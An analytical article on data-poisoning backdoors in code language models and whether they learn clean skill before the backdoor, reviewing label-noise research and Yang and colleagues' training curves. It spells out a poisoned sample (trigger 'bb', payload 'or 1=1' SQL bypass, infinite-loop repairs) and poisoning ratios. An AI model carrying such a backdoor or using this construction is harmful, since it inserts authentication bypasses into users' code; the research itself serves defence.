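# Do code language models learn clean patterns before poisoned ones?

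## What early learning means and where the idea came from

Early learning is the tendency of a neural network to fit what most of its training examples have in common before it fits the examples that contradict the majority. The term comes from research on wrongly labelled data, most of it on images. It now also appears in work on code language models, which are neural networks trained on source code, often with ordinary text, to generate, repair or classify code. An attacker who adds a few doctored examples to the training data can make such a model write harmful code in response to a signal. A defender has some time to prevent this only if the model learns the harmful response after its ordinary skill.

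### A login function with a stray tag

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, give an example of a poisoned login function. The original input describes in English a function that, if the web request is a POST request, looks up the user name and password in a database table called "usuarios", takes the first matching row, closes the connection and returns the result. The desired output is a short piece of Python that does this. In the poisoned version, the letters "bb" appear at three places in the description where they make no sense, as in "usuarios bb table", and the database query in the Python ends with the condition "or 1=1". That condition is always true, so every row of the table satisfies the query whatever password the visitor types, and the function returns the first account it finds.

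The stray "bb" is the trigger, a fragment planted in an input to set off the malicious behaviour. The condition "or 1=1" is the payload, the malicious output that the attacker ties to the trigger. The description and code together form one poisoned sample. The attacker mixes such samples into a dataset that somebody else will use for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset for one task. In Yang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker controls only the poisoned samples, not the model, the training procedure or how the finished model runs. If the attack works, the fine-tuned model has a backdoor, a learned link from trigger to payload that leaves its behaviour on ordinary inputs nearly unchanged.

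The poisoning ratio is the share of training samples that are poisoned. Lyra, a dataset of Python functions that contain database queries, has 1,600 training samples, so a 1% ratio means 16 poisoned samples and a 5% ratio means 80.

Researchers need two scores to describe a backdoored model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs for which the model produces the payload. To measure it, researchers put the trigger into every description in the test set and count how many of the generated programs contain the harmful condition. BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100, measures how much the generated code overlaps, token by token, with a reference answer. Researchers compute it on test inputs without the trigger to estimate the model's ordinary skill. The estimate is rough because BLEU rewards resemblance to the reference and does not check that the program runs. BLEU is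 also almost useless for detecting the attack, since a backdoored model writes clean code on clean inputs and can keep a high score.

### Loss, steps and epochs

A code language model writes one token (a word, a symbol or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the target code using a loss called cross-entropy. The loss for a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss for a whole sample is the average over its tokens.

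"Correct" here means whatever the target contains. Suppose the model has just written the password condition of the login query. In a clean sample, the next token closes the query, and a model that already handles such queries may give it a probability of 0.5. In the poisoned sample, the next token is "or", and the same model may give it a probability of 0.01. That token has a loss of 4.6, and training adjusts the model to reduce it, because nothing in the calculation marks the token as malicious.

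Each training step computes the loss on a batch of samples and shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. For Lyra, Yang and colleagues use 1,600 samples in batches of 12, so an epoch takes 134 steps and their 20 epochs take about 2,700. Copies of the model saved during training are called checkpoints. Measuring BLEU and ASR at each checkpoint gives direct evidence of whether the model learned the task or the backdoor first.

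### Networks that can fit nonsense

The history starts with the finding that neural networks can memorise random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, with random ones, so that no rule connected picture and label. A small version of the image classifier Inception still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures. On new pictures it scored 9.78%, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and the same settings, it also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on new pictures. On ImageNet, which has about a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

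So a network can fit its training data perfectly whether it has learned a rule or memorized a list. Why the same networks find the rule when there is one is still an open question, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) treats it as unsolved. A network that can memorize a million arbitrary labels also has the capacity to memorize 16 poisoned samples ending in "or 1=1". If anything hinders it from learning them, the cause must lie in how training proceeds.

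In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Throughout training, they tracked accuracy on the training images, wrong labels included, and on separate validation images with true labels. Validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell while training accuracy kept climbing. The researchers interpret this to mean that the network first learns simple patterns that many images share, and fits the individual wrong labels afterwards.

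A second experiment supports this. Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one epoch 100 times, each time from a different random starting point. With real data, the network classified many images correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run, as expected if some images fit the common patterns and others do not. With random data, the images differed far less in difficulty. When random pixels replaced the images, the remaining differences were about what chance would produce. When only the labels were random, the differences were somewhat larger than chance would produce, a sign that the network still made some use of patterns the images share.

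The later decline grows with the amount of noise. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) reports the best and final test accuracy of ordinary cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10. With 20% random labels, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.7%. With 50% it fell from 79.4% to 57.9%, and with 80% from 62.9% to 26.1%.

These measurements are on other images, so they don't show what the network does with the mislabelled ones. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) studied those in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*. They flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, trained a 34-layer network, and sorted its predictions for the mislabelled images into true class, wrong label and anything else. At first the network assigned many of these images to their true class, although it had been trained only on the wrong labels for them. Later it predicted the wrong labels instead.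 Liu and colleagues called the two phases early learning and memorisation, the names still in use, and proved that even a simple linear classifier goes through both.

### The same two phases in language models

An arithmetic experiment shows the changeover unusually clearly. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. For instance, the model might see 3012+2473=7143, where the true sum is 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the true one, so correct addition could not produce even part of it. By step 4,000 the model gave the right answer to nearly all of the 2,000 corrupted problems, even though it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. This accuracy began to fall only after step 5,000, as the memorised wrong answers began to appear. The scores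 refer to the first digit of the answer, which largely determines the rest. By the end of training, the model reproduced almost all the wrong sums and still added unseen numbers almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues also examined the layers of the finished model. At the second layer, they could read off the correct first digit for about half of the corrupted problems and the memorised wrong digit for only about a tenth. At the third layer, the wrong digit had almost completely replaced the correct one. The model had kept the rule and learned to override it for particular inputs, which is close to what a backdoor does. But they warn that networks don't always learn the general rule before they memorise. In a well-documented effect called grokking, a network memorises its training data first and finds the general rule much later.

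Early learning looks somewhat different when a model has already been trained on other data. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, a language model trained on general text, to find names of people, places and organisations, with up to half of the labels scrambled. They saw a third phase between the usual two. After a quick rise, performance stayed flat for several epochs before the model began to memorise the wrong labels. With 30% of the labels wrong, performance on this plateau was only 0.9% lower than with clean data. The same architecture without the earlier training showed no such plateau. Of the label-noise results, this is the closest to the case of a code language model, which is also fine-tuned after general training.

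### Why a backdoor is not ordinary noise

Nearly all of this evidence concerns errors scattered at random, and the order of learning is less dependable for other kinds. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) replaced up to 80% of the pictures in two image collections with wrongly labelled pictures from web searches. With random labels, accuracy peaked and then declined, as in earlier work. With web errors it declined much less, and hardly at all on a collection of car models, so the researchers conclude that networks may not learn patterns first on such data. The smaller decline could also arise because web errors often resemble the class they are assigned to, so memorising them may do less damage. *NoiseBench* (2024) provides more direct evidence from the task of finding names in text, where the model was scored after every epoch against both the faulty and the corrected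 labels. The model memorised simulated errors after a delay but began memorising real errors, from both human and automatic labelling, at once.

Networks also learn systematic labelling errors quickly. Li and colleagues report that when labels are wrong in a consistent way, with deer labelled as horses and dogs as cats, the network overfits to the errors within the first few epochs of ordinary training.

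Every poisoned sample in a backdoor attack has the same trigger and the same payload, so the samples amount to a rule that adds "or 1=1" to the query wherever "bb" occurs in the description. A model can learn that rule and apply it to descriptions it has never seen, which is what the ASR measures. Memorising one frog as a truck, by contrast, doesn't help a model label the next frog. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) explains that models learn random errors late because each wrong label pushes the parameters in a different direction. These pushes largely cancel, so the shared patterns dominate the early steps. That explanation doesn't cover poisoned samples, because they all push the parameters in the same direction.

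A model can also fit poisoned and clean samples at once, because clean descriptions do not contain "bb". A wrong label, by contrast, competes with the clean task, since a frog labelled "truck" conflicts with thousands of correctly labelled frogs. Most of the poisoned login function is good code, so training on it helps the model learn the ordinary task.

But poisoned samples are also rare, and models can fail to learn rare patterns. Tänzer and colleagues removed most examples of one kind of name from their training data and found that BERT needed at least 25 of them before it began to recognise that kind, and about 100 before performance levelled off. The remaining examples were correct and consistent, but there were few of them. The figure of 25 does not transfer to backdoors, because a trigger that never varies is surely easier to spot than a class of place names. It also comes from finished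 models, so it shows whether the model learned the class but not when. Still, consistency should make a backdoor faster to learn and scarcity should make it slower, and the label-noise experiments can't show which effect is larger. Yang and colleagues report that code language models do show early learning under attack, but whether that holds in general has to be measured.

The thesis that code language models learn clean patterns before poisoned ones contains three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

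- Clean skill comes first. BLEU on ordinary inputs has to get close to its final level early in training, and the record has to start early enough to catch the rise.
- The backdoor comes later. ASR has to be low at checkpoints where BLEU is already high, and then climb within the same run. A finished model cannot show this: a final ASR of 98% is compatible with either order, and a final ASR near zero may mean only that training stopped too soon for the backdoor to form.
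- The order holds across models and datasets. One run on one dataset shows that the order can occur. With label noise, a change in the kind of error was enough to make the early phase disappear, so other triggers, poisoning ratios, tasks and architectures each need a test of their own.

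## How the effect was reproduced in code models

The main evidence for early learning in code models is a training record that Yang and colleagues made while developing a defence. Their first experiments showed that an attack's success varied with the poisoning ratio, the trigger and the model, and a defender has little control over any of these. So they looked for something that all the attacks had in common, and followed the models' scores from epoch to epoch. They posted the first version of the paper in July 2024 and the third in May 2025, and it appeared in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in January 2026. An earlier version, *DeCE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), has training curves for only one dataset. The journal version adds a second dataset and compares one model's internal states before and after training.

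### Poisoning the data

The experiment starts from three ordinary datasets. Lyra pairs English descriptions with database functions in Python, and Pisces does the same in Java. Both were crowd-sourced, with every sample checked manually, and each has 1,600 samples for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Bugs2Fix pairs faulty Java snippets with corrected ones, and has 46,680 samples for training and 5,835 each for validation and testing. It is part of *CodeXGLUE*, a benchmark that Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) assembled from 14 datasets.

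Yang and colleagues then poisoned 1%, 2% or 5% of the training samples in the two small datasets, Lyra and Pisces, and 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% in Bugs2Fix. The trigger in the English descriptions of Lyra and Pisces was a stray word inserted once, the same word inserted three times, or a rewording of the whole description to fit a fixed grammatical pattern. In the faulty code of Bugs2Fix, it was a changed function name, an added statement that has no effect, or variable names picked to mislead the model. The payload for Lyra and Pisces was a database condition that is always true, as in the login function. For Bugs2Fix, it was an infinite loop, which makes the "repaired" program hang when run.

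Five models went through this procedure: CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with 125 million parameters each, CodeT5 and CodeT5p with 220 million each, and CodeGen with 350 million. All had already been trained on large amounts of source code. Yang and colleagues later attacked three models of 6 to 7 billion parameters, but they report only final scores for those, with no training curves.

### Fine-tuning and measuring

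Every run used batches of 12 samples and a learning rate of 5e-5, which scales how far each step moves the parameters. Every run also used 42 as the random seed, the starting number for random choices such as the order of the samples. Training lasted 20 epochs on Lyra and Pisces and two on Bugs2Fix, lengths the researchers took from earlier work on these datasets.

To track training, they used Lyra with the word inserted three times and Bugs2Fix with the added statement, and measured BLEU and ASR on the validation set after each epoch. The two datasets differ greatly in size, so an epoch covers a very different number of examples on each. The table uses the highest ratio that Yang and colleagues tried on each dataset.

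| | Lyra | Bugs2Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 1,600 | 46,680 |
| Highest poisoning ratio | 5% | 1% |
| Poisoned samples at that ratio | 80 | about 467 |
| Steps per epoch | 134 | 3,890 |
| Epochs | 20 | 2 |
| Steps in the whole run | about 2,680 | 7,780 |

With 80 poisoned samples among 1,600, a batch of 12 contains 0.6 poisoned samples on average. Slightly more than half of all batches contain none, and most of the others contain one alongside eleven clean samples. By the end of the third epoch, a model has taken about 400 steps and been trained on each poisoned sample three times, for a total of 240 exposures to the trigger.

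### The curves for Lyra and Bugs2Fix

On Lyra, the attack success rate started low, then rose suddenly to nearly 90% by the third epoch of ordinary cross-entropy training. BLEU on clean inputs stayed flat. Yang and colleagues interpret this as early learning, with a critical point after which the models learn the trigger.

If the first measurement came at the end of the first epoch, the jump happened between about steps 134 and 400 of a 2,680-step run. The early phase on Lyra is therefore short, and a defender who hoped to stop training before the backdoor formed would have one epoch, perhaps two, to do so.

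The figure of nearly 90% probably doesn't describe all five models. After training with the same dataset and trigger and 5% poisoning, CodeBERT produces the payload for only 57% of triggered test inputs and GraphCodeBERT for 81%. The figure fits the other three models much better, since they end at about 98%. CodeBERT could have reached 90% and then fallen, but a slower or weaker rise seems more likely.

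For Bugs2Fix, Yang and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which the model lacks the backdoor at first and learns it later while BLEU stays level. This curve is much weaker evidence because the run lasted two epochs and was measured once per epoch. The two measurements can show that ASR was higher at the end than in the middle, but not whether it jumped suddenly or climbed steadily.

The first of those points also comes late, after 3,890 steps, which is longer than the entire Lyra run. At 1% poisoning, the trigger has appeared 467 times in training by then. If the models had learned this backdoor as quickly as the one on Lyra, the jump would have ended long before the first measurement. Because a delay is visible even with such sparse measurements, the models must have needed many more steps on Bugs2Fix. The lower poisoning ratio and the different trigger might explain this, but the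 two curves differ in dataset, task, trigger and payload, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters.

Flat BLEU also means less on a repair task because a corrected snippet is usually almost the same as the faulty one, so a model can score well by copying its input. *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (2023) reports that, on a repair dataset outside *CodeXGLUE*, returning each faulty program unchanged earned a BLEU of 90.80 and repaired nothing, while a trained comparison model scored 88.67. In Yang and colleagues' results for models trained on clean data, the five models' scores range from 60.6 to 76.1 on Lyra, but only from 69.3 to 72.5 on Bugs2Fix. If BLEU barely separates one repair model from another, it may also barely change as a model learns to repair. The share of bugs correctly fixed at each checkpoint would be a better measure of clean skill.

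### What a flat BLEU curve leaves open

The evidence that models learn clean patterns before poisoned ones is stronger on Lyra. At an early checkpoint, BLEU was already close to its final level while the attack success rate (ASR) was still low, and ASR rose later in the same run. This is consistent with clean-first learning from the second epoch on.

But nobody observed the models learning the clean skill. The flat curve means that BLEU had almost levelled off by the first measurement, so it rose either in the first 134 steps or before fine-tuning began. The curve is presumably not perfectly flat, since Yang and colleagues mention some improvement over the epochs in a later comparison of loss functions. The models may have learned to write database functions within those 134 steps, or they may have already gained most of the ability from their earlier training on source code. In the second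 case, they only had to adapt an existing skill during fine-tuning, but had to learn the backdoor from scratch. Measuring BLEU before the first step would help to distinguish these cases.

Counting in steps also favours the clean task, because each epoch on Lyra contains 1,520 clean samples and only 80 poisoned ones. The models had seen 240 poisoned samples by the time ASR reached nearly 90%. They had seen 240 clean samples by about step 21, but no BLEU score exists for that step. If BLEU was still poor then, the backdoor is easier to learn per sample and comes later only because its samples are rare. A defender may not care, since the delay is useful either way, but the difference matters for explaining the delay and predicting how it would change with more poison.

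A sudden jump in ASR is also compatible with gradual learning that began in the first few steps. An output counts as a success only if it contains the whole payload, so a half-learned backdoor scores the same as none. Suppose that, for descriptions containing "bb", the model at first gives "or" a probability of 0.01 and the quotation mark that closes the query 0.5. Some steps later, "or" has risen to 0.4 and the quotation mark has fallen to 0.45. The loss on "or" has dropped from 4.6 to 0.9, so most of the learning has already happened. But a model that always writes its most probable token still closes the query, and ASR is still zero. A little more training makes "or" the most probable token, and if that happens for most descriptions at around the same time, ASR rises suddenly.

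BLEU gives partial credit for every stretch of matching tokens, so a function with the wrong column in its query can still score well. Because ASR gives no partial credit for the backdoor, comparing the two scores biases the result towards finding that models learn the clean task first. It would be fairer to compare ASR with the share of clean outputs that match the reference exactly, which would surely rise later than BLEU does.

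Using a single seed is a more ordinary weakness, but the published scores suggest that it matters. When Yang and colleagues planted the stray word once per description, the finished CodeBERT scored a clean BLEU of 59.0 at 1% poisoning, 45.4 at 2% and 55.8 at 5%. More poison can hardly explain why the score fell by nearly 14 points and then rose by 10. Such large differences between runs could also change the epoch at which a backdoor appears.

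The random choice of test inputs matters less. When the five models train on Lyra with a word trigger and no defence, their final ASRs are all multiples of 1/165, although the test set has 200 samples, probably because only about 165 of the reference programs have a place for the payload. With that many inputs, an ASR of 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points, far too small to produce the jump. A larger test set would not reduce the variation caused by the seed, because every input goes to the same trained model.

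### The hidden states of CodeT5

Yang and colleagues also looked for the trigger in CodeT5's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network uses to represent its input. They took the last layer's hidden states for Lyra samples with and without the trigger, and reduced each to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They could then plot each sample as a point on a plane.

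The researchers plotted samples with and without the trigger for CodeT5 before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on clean data and after fine-tuning on poisoned data. Before fine-tuning, the two kinds of sample were spread fairly evenly. After clean fine-tuning, the points were closer together, which the researchers took to mean that the model could not distinguish the two kinds. After poisoned fine-tuning, the points were more dispersed, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned the trigger's features.

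The change after poisoned training is expected. This CodeT5 produces the payload for 98.8% of triggered inputs and still has a clean BLEU of 70.6, so it must represent triggered and clean inputs differently somewhere. The comparison includes no hidden states from the first few epochs, so it can't show when the difference arose or whether the model learned the clean task before the backdoor.

The conclusion about the clean model is also less certain than it sounds. Principal component analysis keeps the largest differences between samples, and in a set of database functions those are probably differences in what the functions do. Reducing hundreds of numbers to two can hide a small but consistent difference caused by a stray word, so the clean model may well encode "bb" without using it. A wider spread of points also doesn't mean that triggered and clean points are separated.

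A more sensitive method would be to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the full hidden states. It would have to predict the upcoming payload, not the presence of the trigger, because "bb" is in the input and a probe could probably detect it in any version of the model. Such a probe, applied at each checkpoint at the point in the code where the payload would begin, could detect the backdoor forming before ASR changes.

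### Later measurements

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closest to a replication in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* They fine-tuned three code models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ (called CodeT5p above) and PLBART, to summarise Java functions in English. Their simplest trigger was a line that prints an error only if 1 is less than 0, so the error never prints. The payload was a fixed summary, such as a statement that the function safely loads training data from the disk. They trained on 10,000 samples with a batch size of 1 for up to ten epochs and compared ASR across epochs.

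With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was above 99% after the first epoch. With 0.05% poisoned (five samples), the average success rate for CodeT5 and PLBART stayed below 0.01% for three epochs and then rose considerably. When Wang and colleagues pooled the results for 0.05% and 0.1% poisoning, the success rate was significantly lower in the first three epochs than in the next seven.

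The result at 5% is consistent with the delay on Lyra. With one sample per batch, an epoch takes 10,000 steps and includes 500 poisoned samples at a 5% poisoning rate. Training on Lyra takes more than six epochs to reach that number. If the summarisation models went through an early phase as short as the one on Lyra, it ended well before the first measurement.

For the same reason, we can conclude little from the change coming around the third epoch in both studies. On Lyra, three epochs are about 400 steps and 240 encounters with a poisoned sample. For Wang and colleagues' models with five poisoned samples, they are 30,000 steps and 15 encounters. In each of those 15, the poisoned sample was alone in its batch, with no clean samples to dilute its effect. Wang and colleagues found that at 0.1% poisoning, raising the batch size from 1 to 32 lowered the average ASR from more than 80% to less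 than 5%.

This experiment confirms that a backdoor can remain absent for a long time and then appear. It doesn't establish that the ordinary skill came first, because the paper has no curve of clean BLEU to compare with the ASRs. It seems very likely that a model that has processed 30,000 functions can summarise code about as well as it ever will, but that is an inference. The two studies are also not fully independent, because David Lo co-wrote both.

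Wang and colleagues also found that a backdoor can fade while training continues on the same data. With five poisoned samples and the fixed trigger, the ASR of CodeT5+ fell from above 90% at the fourth epoch to about 25% at the tenth, so testing only the finished model would have missed the attack's earlier success. The researchers suspect that the model had begun to memorise the five samples whole and so no longer recognised the trigger in unfamiliar code.

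*GUARD* (2025), a defence for models that reason in words before they write code, compares itself with the method of Yang and colleagues and repeats their early-learning explanation without testing it. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that attack success and ordinary benchmark scores rose together in reasoning models outside the code setting, so the delay is not universal. No independent group appears to have repeated the paired measurement of BLEU and ASR at the same checkpoints in a code model in 2025 or 2026, and there seems to be no published critique of it.

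### A sharper test (the author's proposal)

A better test could keep the set-up for CodeT5 on Lyra, with its 80 poisoned samples, batches of 12 and learning rate of 5e-5, and change only what researchers measure and how often. They would score the model before the first step, every ten steps for the first three epochs, and once an epoch after that, for a total of 58 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the model would write 400 short programs, one with and one without the trigger for each of the 200 validation samples, which takes a manageable amount of compute for a model of this size.

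*Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models* (2023) is a precedent for frequent measurement. It recorded ASR every 500 steps while fine-tuning an already backdoored PLBART on code repair, to find out how fast the model forgot the backdoor. At the two highest learning rates, ASR dropped sharply within about 1,000 steps. Measuring every 3,890 steps, as was done for Bugs2Fix, would have missed the whole decline.

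The test should track the loss on payload tokens separately from the loss on ordinary tokens, because the overall loss would hardly change even if the model learned the backdoor completely. "or 1=1" is about four tokens long, so the 80 payloads make up some 320 of the roughly 93,000 target tokens in Lyra, or about 0.3%. To measure how well the model has learned the backdoor, researchers would give it a triggered description and the correct code up to the end of the password condition, then record the probability it assigns to "or". They should plot that first token separately from the rest of the payload, since a model that has written "or" will probably predict "1=1" easily.

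If the probability of "or" also rises when the measurement is repeated on the same descriptions without the trigger, the model has learned that such queries sometimes end in "or 1=1", but not yet that "bb" is the signal. For the clean task, the best tokens to track are those inside the query, such as table and column names. Any model trained on code can already predict most brackets and keywords, so including them would make it seem that the model learned the clean task earlier than it did.

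Researchers would compare the timing by noting the step at which each score first reaches half its final value. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the fully trained CodeT5 has a BLEU of 70.6 and an ASR of 98.8%, so the halfway marks would be 35.3 and 49.4%. If BLEU starts well above zero, the midpoint between its starting and final values is a better mark, and the same midpoint would work for the two losses. If ASR peaks and then declines, as it did for CodeT5+, its mark should be half the peak. Researchers should also find the halfway step for the share of clean outputs that exactly match the reference, because that score is as strict as ASR.

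Finding out which skill a model learns first requires timing each one separately. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures the speed of an attack by the number of epochs until ASR reaches 90% and clean accuracy is within 5% of a clean model's. Because both conditions must hold, the count shows when the model has learned the slower skill, but not which skill that was.

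It would also help to plot the backdoor against the number of poisoned samples seen, and the clean task against the number of clean samples seen. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports attack success rate both by training step and by poisoned samples seen. With more poisoned samples per batch, the attack succeeded in slightly fewer steps but required more poisoned samples. Similarly, the model could learn the backdoor on Lyra after the clean task when measured in steps, but before it when measured in samples of each kind.

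A harmless control could show how much of the delay is due to rarity. Researchers would put another stray word, say "cc", into 80 more descriptions and add a fixed, harmless comment to the code where the payload would go. If the model learns the comment and the payload at about the same time, then it learns any rare rule late on this dataset, and the early phase is not specific to poison.

All of this needs at least five seeds, each with a new choice of samples to poison. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, recommends reporting averages and standard deviations over multiple runs, and the same reason applies to a claim about timing. For each seed, researchers would subtract the clean task's halfway step from the backdoor's. If the difference is positive for every seed, for the losses as well as for BLEU and ASR, CodeT5 learns the clean task first on Lyra.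 If the loss on "or" starts to fall in the first few dozen steps, along with the loss on table and column names, and only ASR lags, then most of the delay Yang and colleagues observed comes from how ASR is counted.

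## Why the clean pattern would be learned first

Each training step moves the model's parameters according to the gradient, a list of numbers that sets the direction and size of the move. Every token in a batch, clean or malicious, contributes to that gradient. Explaining the learning order requires knowing how large these contributions are and how they change as the model learns.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

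Before a code model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, also called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct token's probability, which works out as

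loss = −z(correct) + ln Σ exp(zⱼ).

Differentiating this with respect to each raw score gives the gradient. The second term gives pᵢ for every token, and the first term subtracts 1 for the correct token only. The gradient is therefore p − y, where y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Each difference between a probability and its target is called a residual.

Suppose that, at the point in the login query where the password condition ends, the model gives "or" a probability of 0.01 and the quotation mark that closes the query 0.5. In a poisoned sample, the residual is −0.99 for "or", +0.5 for the quotation mark, and +0.49 for all other tokens combined. Training moves each score in the opposite direction from its residual, so the score of "or" rises and the others fall. In a clean sample, the residual is −0.5 for the quotation mark and +0.01 for "or".

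A parameter's step also depends on how strongly the parameter affects each raw score. Liu and colleagues write the gradient for a whole network as an average over samples, where each sample contributes this effect multiplied by p − y. A wrong label changes only p − y. In a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, a weight's effect on the score is equal to the input it multiplies.

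### The theorem for a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues prove early learning for such a classifier with two classes. The inputs are points in d dimensions. Points of one class scatter around a centre v and points of the other around −v, where v has length 1 and the scatter has standard deviation σ in every direction. Each label is replaced, with probability Δ, by the result of a fair coin toss, so about Δ/2 of the labels are wrong. The classifier starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent on cross-entropy.

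The theorem needs σ to be below a limit that depends on Δ. It also needs the number of samples n and the number of dimensions d to grow together, with d/n between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. If 20% of the labels are wrong, for instance, there must be between 0.8 and 1 dimensions per sample. Under these conditions, there is a step T for which three results hold, with a probability that approaches 1 as n and d grow:

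- Up to step T, the updates point substantially towards v, the direction that separates the true classes. The classifier assigns about half of the mislabelled points to their true class at the start and more than 99.99% at step T.
- Over the same steps, the residuals of correctly labelled points shrink on average and those of mislabelled points grow.
- If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every wrong label.

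At the start, all residuals are about the same size, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the summed gradient. The random parts of the inputs largely cancel, and the parts along v add up. Once the classifier has aligned with v, it gets the correctly labelled points right and their residuals shrink. The mislabelled points then supply a larger share of the gradient, and with this many dimensions there is always a boundary that fits them too.

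The theorem doesn't prove when the wrong labels take over. In the proof, T is the first step at which the classifier's weight along v reaches 0.1. With small steps, the residuals of correctly labelled points have shrunk by only about a tenth by then, and those points still dominate the gradient. The evidence for a takeover comes from Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, which also recorded the residuals. The correctly labelled images dominated at first, but their residuals shrank until those of the mislabelled images were larger.

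One reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues called the theorem's setting highly contrived because it requires clusters so small that "all instances are almost identical". This is only partly fair, because the scatter is small in any single direction but adds up over many dimensions, so two points of the same class can lie far apart. But the small σ does mean that the two classes hardly overlap, which makes the clean task easy. The reviewer also objected that n has to be close to d, and noticed that the linear model in the accompanying simulation began to memorise after very few steps. The theorem is therefore compatible with an early phase as short as the one on Lyra.

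Other proofs extend the result beyond linear classifiers. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer network whose inputs each contain one patch that indicates the class and one patch of random noise. At the end of the first stage of training, the network fits all the clean samples and assigns all the mislabelled ones to their true class. Later it uses the noise patches to fit a fixed share of the wrong labels. The proof requires the number of samples times the squared signal-to-noise ratio to stay roughly constant. *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model learns clean examples before mislabelled ones within the first epoch. Training beyond that epoch lowers the test error if the share of wrong labels is below a threshold, and may raise it otherwise.

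Liu et al. and Han et al. study wrong labels that are random and share no trigger. The proofs make it credible that residuals on clean examples shrink during training, but they don't predict how long a model takes to learn a shared trigger.

### 1,520 clean samples and 80 poisoned ones

Suppose each sample in Lyra, at 5% poisoning, has one decisive token, and the model initially gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.1. Every residual then has a size of 0.9. The residuals add up to 1,520 × 0.9 = 1,368 for the clean samples and 80 × 0.9 = 72 for the poisoned ones, so the poisoned samples contribute 5% of the total.

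Now suppose the model has learned to give each clean token a probability of 0.98 but has made no progress on the poisoned ones. The clean total falls to 1,520 × 0.02, or about 30, while the poisoned total stays at 72, so the poisoned samples now supply 70% of the signal. The two totals are equal when the clean residuals are about 0.047, which means the model gives the clean tokens a probability of about 95%.

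These totals explain why the model learns the clean task quickly at the start, but they don't by themselves explain why it learns the backdoor later. The total of 72 is present from the first step. If the trigger had its own parameters, the clean samples would not affect it, and the model would learn the backdoor steadily at a slower pace. The fading of the clean residuals matters only if the two tasks compete for the same parameters.

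The clean and poisoned samples do compete where the query ends. Suppose all 1,600 samples have such a point and the model gives "or" a probability of 0.01 there. Each poisoned sample pushes the score of "or" up with a strength of 0.99, or about 79 in total, while each clean sample pushes it down with a strength of 0.01, or about 15 in total. The net push is therefore upwards even at the first step.

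A model that doesn't yet use the trigger would raise the probability of "or" equally in all descriptions until the two totals balance. That happens at a probability of 0.05, the share of poisoned samples, where both totals are 76. During this first stage, the loss on "or" in poisoned samples would fall from 4.6 to 3.0, but ASR would stay at zero because a token with a probability of 0.05 is almost never the most probable. After that, the model can reduce the loss at this position only by distinguishing descriptions with "bb" from those without.

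These two stages are an inference from the formula, and a model that learns the trigger quickly would skip the first. During the first stage, the loss on "or" would pause near 3.0, and the model would give "or" the same probability whether or not the description contains "bb". At 1% poisoning, the balance is at a probability of 0.01, which is where the model in this example starts, so there would be no first stage.

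### The argument from unbounded gradients

Yang and colleagues explain the rise of the backdoor differently. They write the gradient for a token as −y/p times a second factor from backpropagation. When the model assigns a poisoned sample's target token a probability p close to zero, 1/p is very large. They argue that this unbounded gradient gives more and more weight to the poisoned samples, until the model overfits to the trigger.

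The formula is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because −1/p is the derivative of the loss with respect to the probability, and training can't change a probability directly. Training changes the parameters, which change the raw scores, and the softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The derivative of the correct token's probability with respect to its raw score is p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is tiny. Multiplying the two derivatives gives −1/p × p(1 − p) = −(1 − p), the residual from before.

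| Probability of the correct token | 1/p | p(1 − p) | Size of the gradient on its raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
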